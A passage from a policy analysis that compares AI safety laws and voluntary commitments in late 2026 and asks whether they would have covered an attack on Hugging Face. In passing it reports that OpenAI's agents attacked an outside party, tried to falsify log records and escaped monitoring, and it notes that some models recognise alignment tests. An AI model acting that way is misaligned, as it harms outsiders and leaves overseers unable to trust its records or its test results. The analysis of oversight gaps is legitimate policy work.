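Neither provision would clearly have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so the 45-day rule would not have applied to it. A 30-day deadline starting from the June 27 security alarm would have expired on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended. The 72-hour deadline would have been early enough, but it would have applied only if OpenAI had recognised agents on an internal server as an imminent threat to national security, which is hard to imagine.

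Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Cruz was still working with senators from both parties on another bill on catastrophic risk, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled.

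The federal government reviews some models before release, under an executive order from June 2026. The review is voluntary and its rules are confidential. In August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat all developers alike.

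### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Providers of these models must:

- evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
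- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties.

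The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to write a safety and security framework, monitor their models after release and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce.

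The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident. A company has two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All five companies later signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluation but cannot lead to a fine. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

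The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface, or to its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft and use outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than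 $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessment results with each new model and to disclose how far outsiders took part, but it does not require an outside audit. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

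New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who amended it in early 2026 to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports.

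| | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yes | In the Code, with exceptions | No, but developers disclose outside involvement | No |
| Monitoring | Yes, in training and use | Yes, including after release | Risks from internal use | As the developer's framework describes |
| Security | Prevent unintended access by models | Protect models and infrastructure | Publish measures against theft of models | Publish measures against theft of models |
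| Incident reports | To the board | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Who sees results | The board | AI Office; the public sees summaries | Emergency services office and the public | State office and the public |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of that revenue. The state laws therefore rely heavily on publicity, whistleblowers and the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

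In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers also passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the July attack to the European AI Office and the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments suggesting that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

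Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, but a lawyer could easily argue that a few false log entries do not meet that standard.

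European law has a different gap, because it mainly covers models that a company has placed on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal prototype, so any duty to report the incident might have arisen only because a few ran on a public model. OpenAI did report it, but may not have been required to.

California does better on internal models in one respect, because it requires a developer's published framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. An official who read the quarterly summaries carefully might have asked OpenAI whether its monitors covered its hacking tests. But the company writes the summaries itself, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to send in an evaluator or stop a test.

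### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress could override state laws through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A 2025 Senate bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

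In June 2026, critics attacked the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that it would limit how far states could go, not just set a minimum. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft from September that offered more in exchange for overriding state AI laws. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models.

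By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, including a revised bill from Trahan. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the current federal review is not entirely voluntary.

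### How law can use a technical measure

Legislators can require audits, but they can also use them in other ways. Existing laws and recent bills use technical measures in four ways, some of which depend more than others on the quality of the test.

The simplest legal approach is to make a technical measure compulsory, as the EU does with adversarial testing and New York City does with bias audits of hiring tools. A company then has to run the test but may not have to change anything after a bad result.

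The EU also lets companies show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the Code of Practice. Companies like this because they know what is enough to comply. But a weak test could then protect a company from the law, and weak tests are quite likely because some models can recognise alignment tests. California's rule on companion chatbots avoids some of this risk by requiring "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts without naming a specific method.

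Law can also help the people who do the testing. The Commission can force a provider to give experts access, and signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against outside researchers for assessing their models or publishing what they find. A 2026 bill described by the law firm King & Spalding would require developers to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it. By contrast, the METR team at Anthropic has access only because the company agreed.

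Finally, officials can order a repair or stop a release based on test results. The EU's rules and the December bills give officials this power, but California's and New York's laws do not. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that would have made government evaluation compulsory before release but given the evaluator no power to block a model. Developers could also have gone ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have let models through by default. The institute also noted that, because there are only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

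Government testers have problems with independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre that evaluates AI models, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president could use such an arrangement to get a favoured company's model released or a critic's model delayed.

### When promises take the place of law

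Critics of voluntary measures make two related objections. Promises may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, and companies can then withdraw the promises.

The timing of the accord seems to support the first objection. Asked about regulation that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and its internal and external reviews, but did not describe a law he would like to see. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really put self-regulation ahead of their share price.

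But the accord probably did not defeat the bill. The bipartisan talks had stalled before anybody signed the accord, and Cruz gave other reasons for objecting. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. By December, members of Congress had proposed much stronger bills, so any delay the accord caused in legislation was short.

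Anthropic provides a clearer example of a company withdrawing a promise. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to a unilateral pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to stop while its competitors went ahead. The company promised regular risk reports instead. METR later criticised one of them for understating how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

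Kaplan's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But that competition already existed in 2023. The company dropped its promise when keeping it might have hurt its business, which is when the promise would have mattered most.

SB 53 was already in force that February and did not prevent the change. The law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a California company can be fined for violating its own. But the company may replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

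### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, which it launched in the United States in 1989. Every member had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and communicating with neighbours. In its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside audits, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

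Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official US data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies with worse pollution records than their peers were more likely to join. Members improved more slowly than non-members, even though they had more room to improve. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a poor performer can use its membership to look responsible without spending the money to become so.

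Because the study was not an experiment, members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show. The comparison would also miss any benefit that spread to the whole industry. A later study of a different outcome was more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds.

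Who suffers the harm may explain both results. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this is right, AI companies will probably keep voluntary promises about failures that hurt them directly, such as agents deleting company files or stealing company passwords. They have less reason to keep promises that mainly protect outsiders, such as Hugging Face.

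The White House accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in that it asks for outside auditors. It also has only six corporate signatories, while the trade association had well over a hundred members, so a company that does nothing will be easier to notice. But it lacks explicit sanctions for companies that don't comply, which King and Lenox thought was the decisive weakness of Responsible Care.

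### What voluntary measures can contribute to law

Legislators often copy what companies have already tried, which gives supporters a good reply to the substitution objection. In 2025 Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies although no federal law required them to (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that California and New York law required frameworks and published evaluations. Because the largest companies were already doing this, legislators knew the duty was workable, and those companies found it harder to argue that the cost would ruin them.

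California wrote into law the measures that companies had already accepted and left out those they had not, such as compulsory outside audits. A law modelled on current practice will stop companies from falling below it, but it might not require the best of them to do more.

The other reply is that premature rules can lock in poor tests. The EU set its threshold of 10^25 calculations when training compute was a better guide to a model's ability than it is now. New York City's audit law measures one kind of unfairness with one ratio. If Congress had prescribed particular alignment tests in 2024, developers might now be passing them with models that recognise the tests.

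This is a strong argument against writing a specific test into a statute, but a much weaker one against regulating at all. Legislators can set the duty in law and let technical staff revise the test. The bill that King & Spalding describes would define frontier models by their capabilities, and a board would periodically reassess the evaluations used to decide which models qualify. Other useful rules hardly depend on tests, so they will still work when today's evaluations are out of date. These include a duty to report incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns and a regulator's right to enter company premises.

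### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for a federal law that would go well beyond the accord. Developers would have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and answer to the government for the results. As The Decoder reported, they would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also proposed rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one. That resembles the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

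Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. The most novel part is a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

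Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The legal version would be roughly four to six times as long. The difference is a fair measure of how much competition limits voluntary restraint, because Anthropic would accept a much longer delay if its competitors had to accept it too. The voluntary version is still useful because it lets the company learn what it loses by waiting and what its staff can check in that time.

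*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposal outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Here the accusation is that Anthropic wants rules that it can easily afford but its competitors cannot.

The charge should be taken seriously, because Anthropic would gain from some of these rules. It already has METR's evaluators in its offices and a staff that writes risk reports, while a new competitor would have to pay for both from the start. A compulsory wait could also help whichever company is ahead to stay there. But the wait would hurt most for a company whose models contribute a lot to building the next ones, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's do.

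Anthropic's motives also do not determine whether the rules are good. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small developers, as California does, and by funding evaluators with a revenue-based levy. Sacks's charge would look stronger if Anthropic opposed those changes.

President Trump, whom Sacks advises, could also veto any such law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a narrower law that addresses the main concerns. A stronger law would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in both houses required to override a veto.
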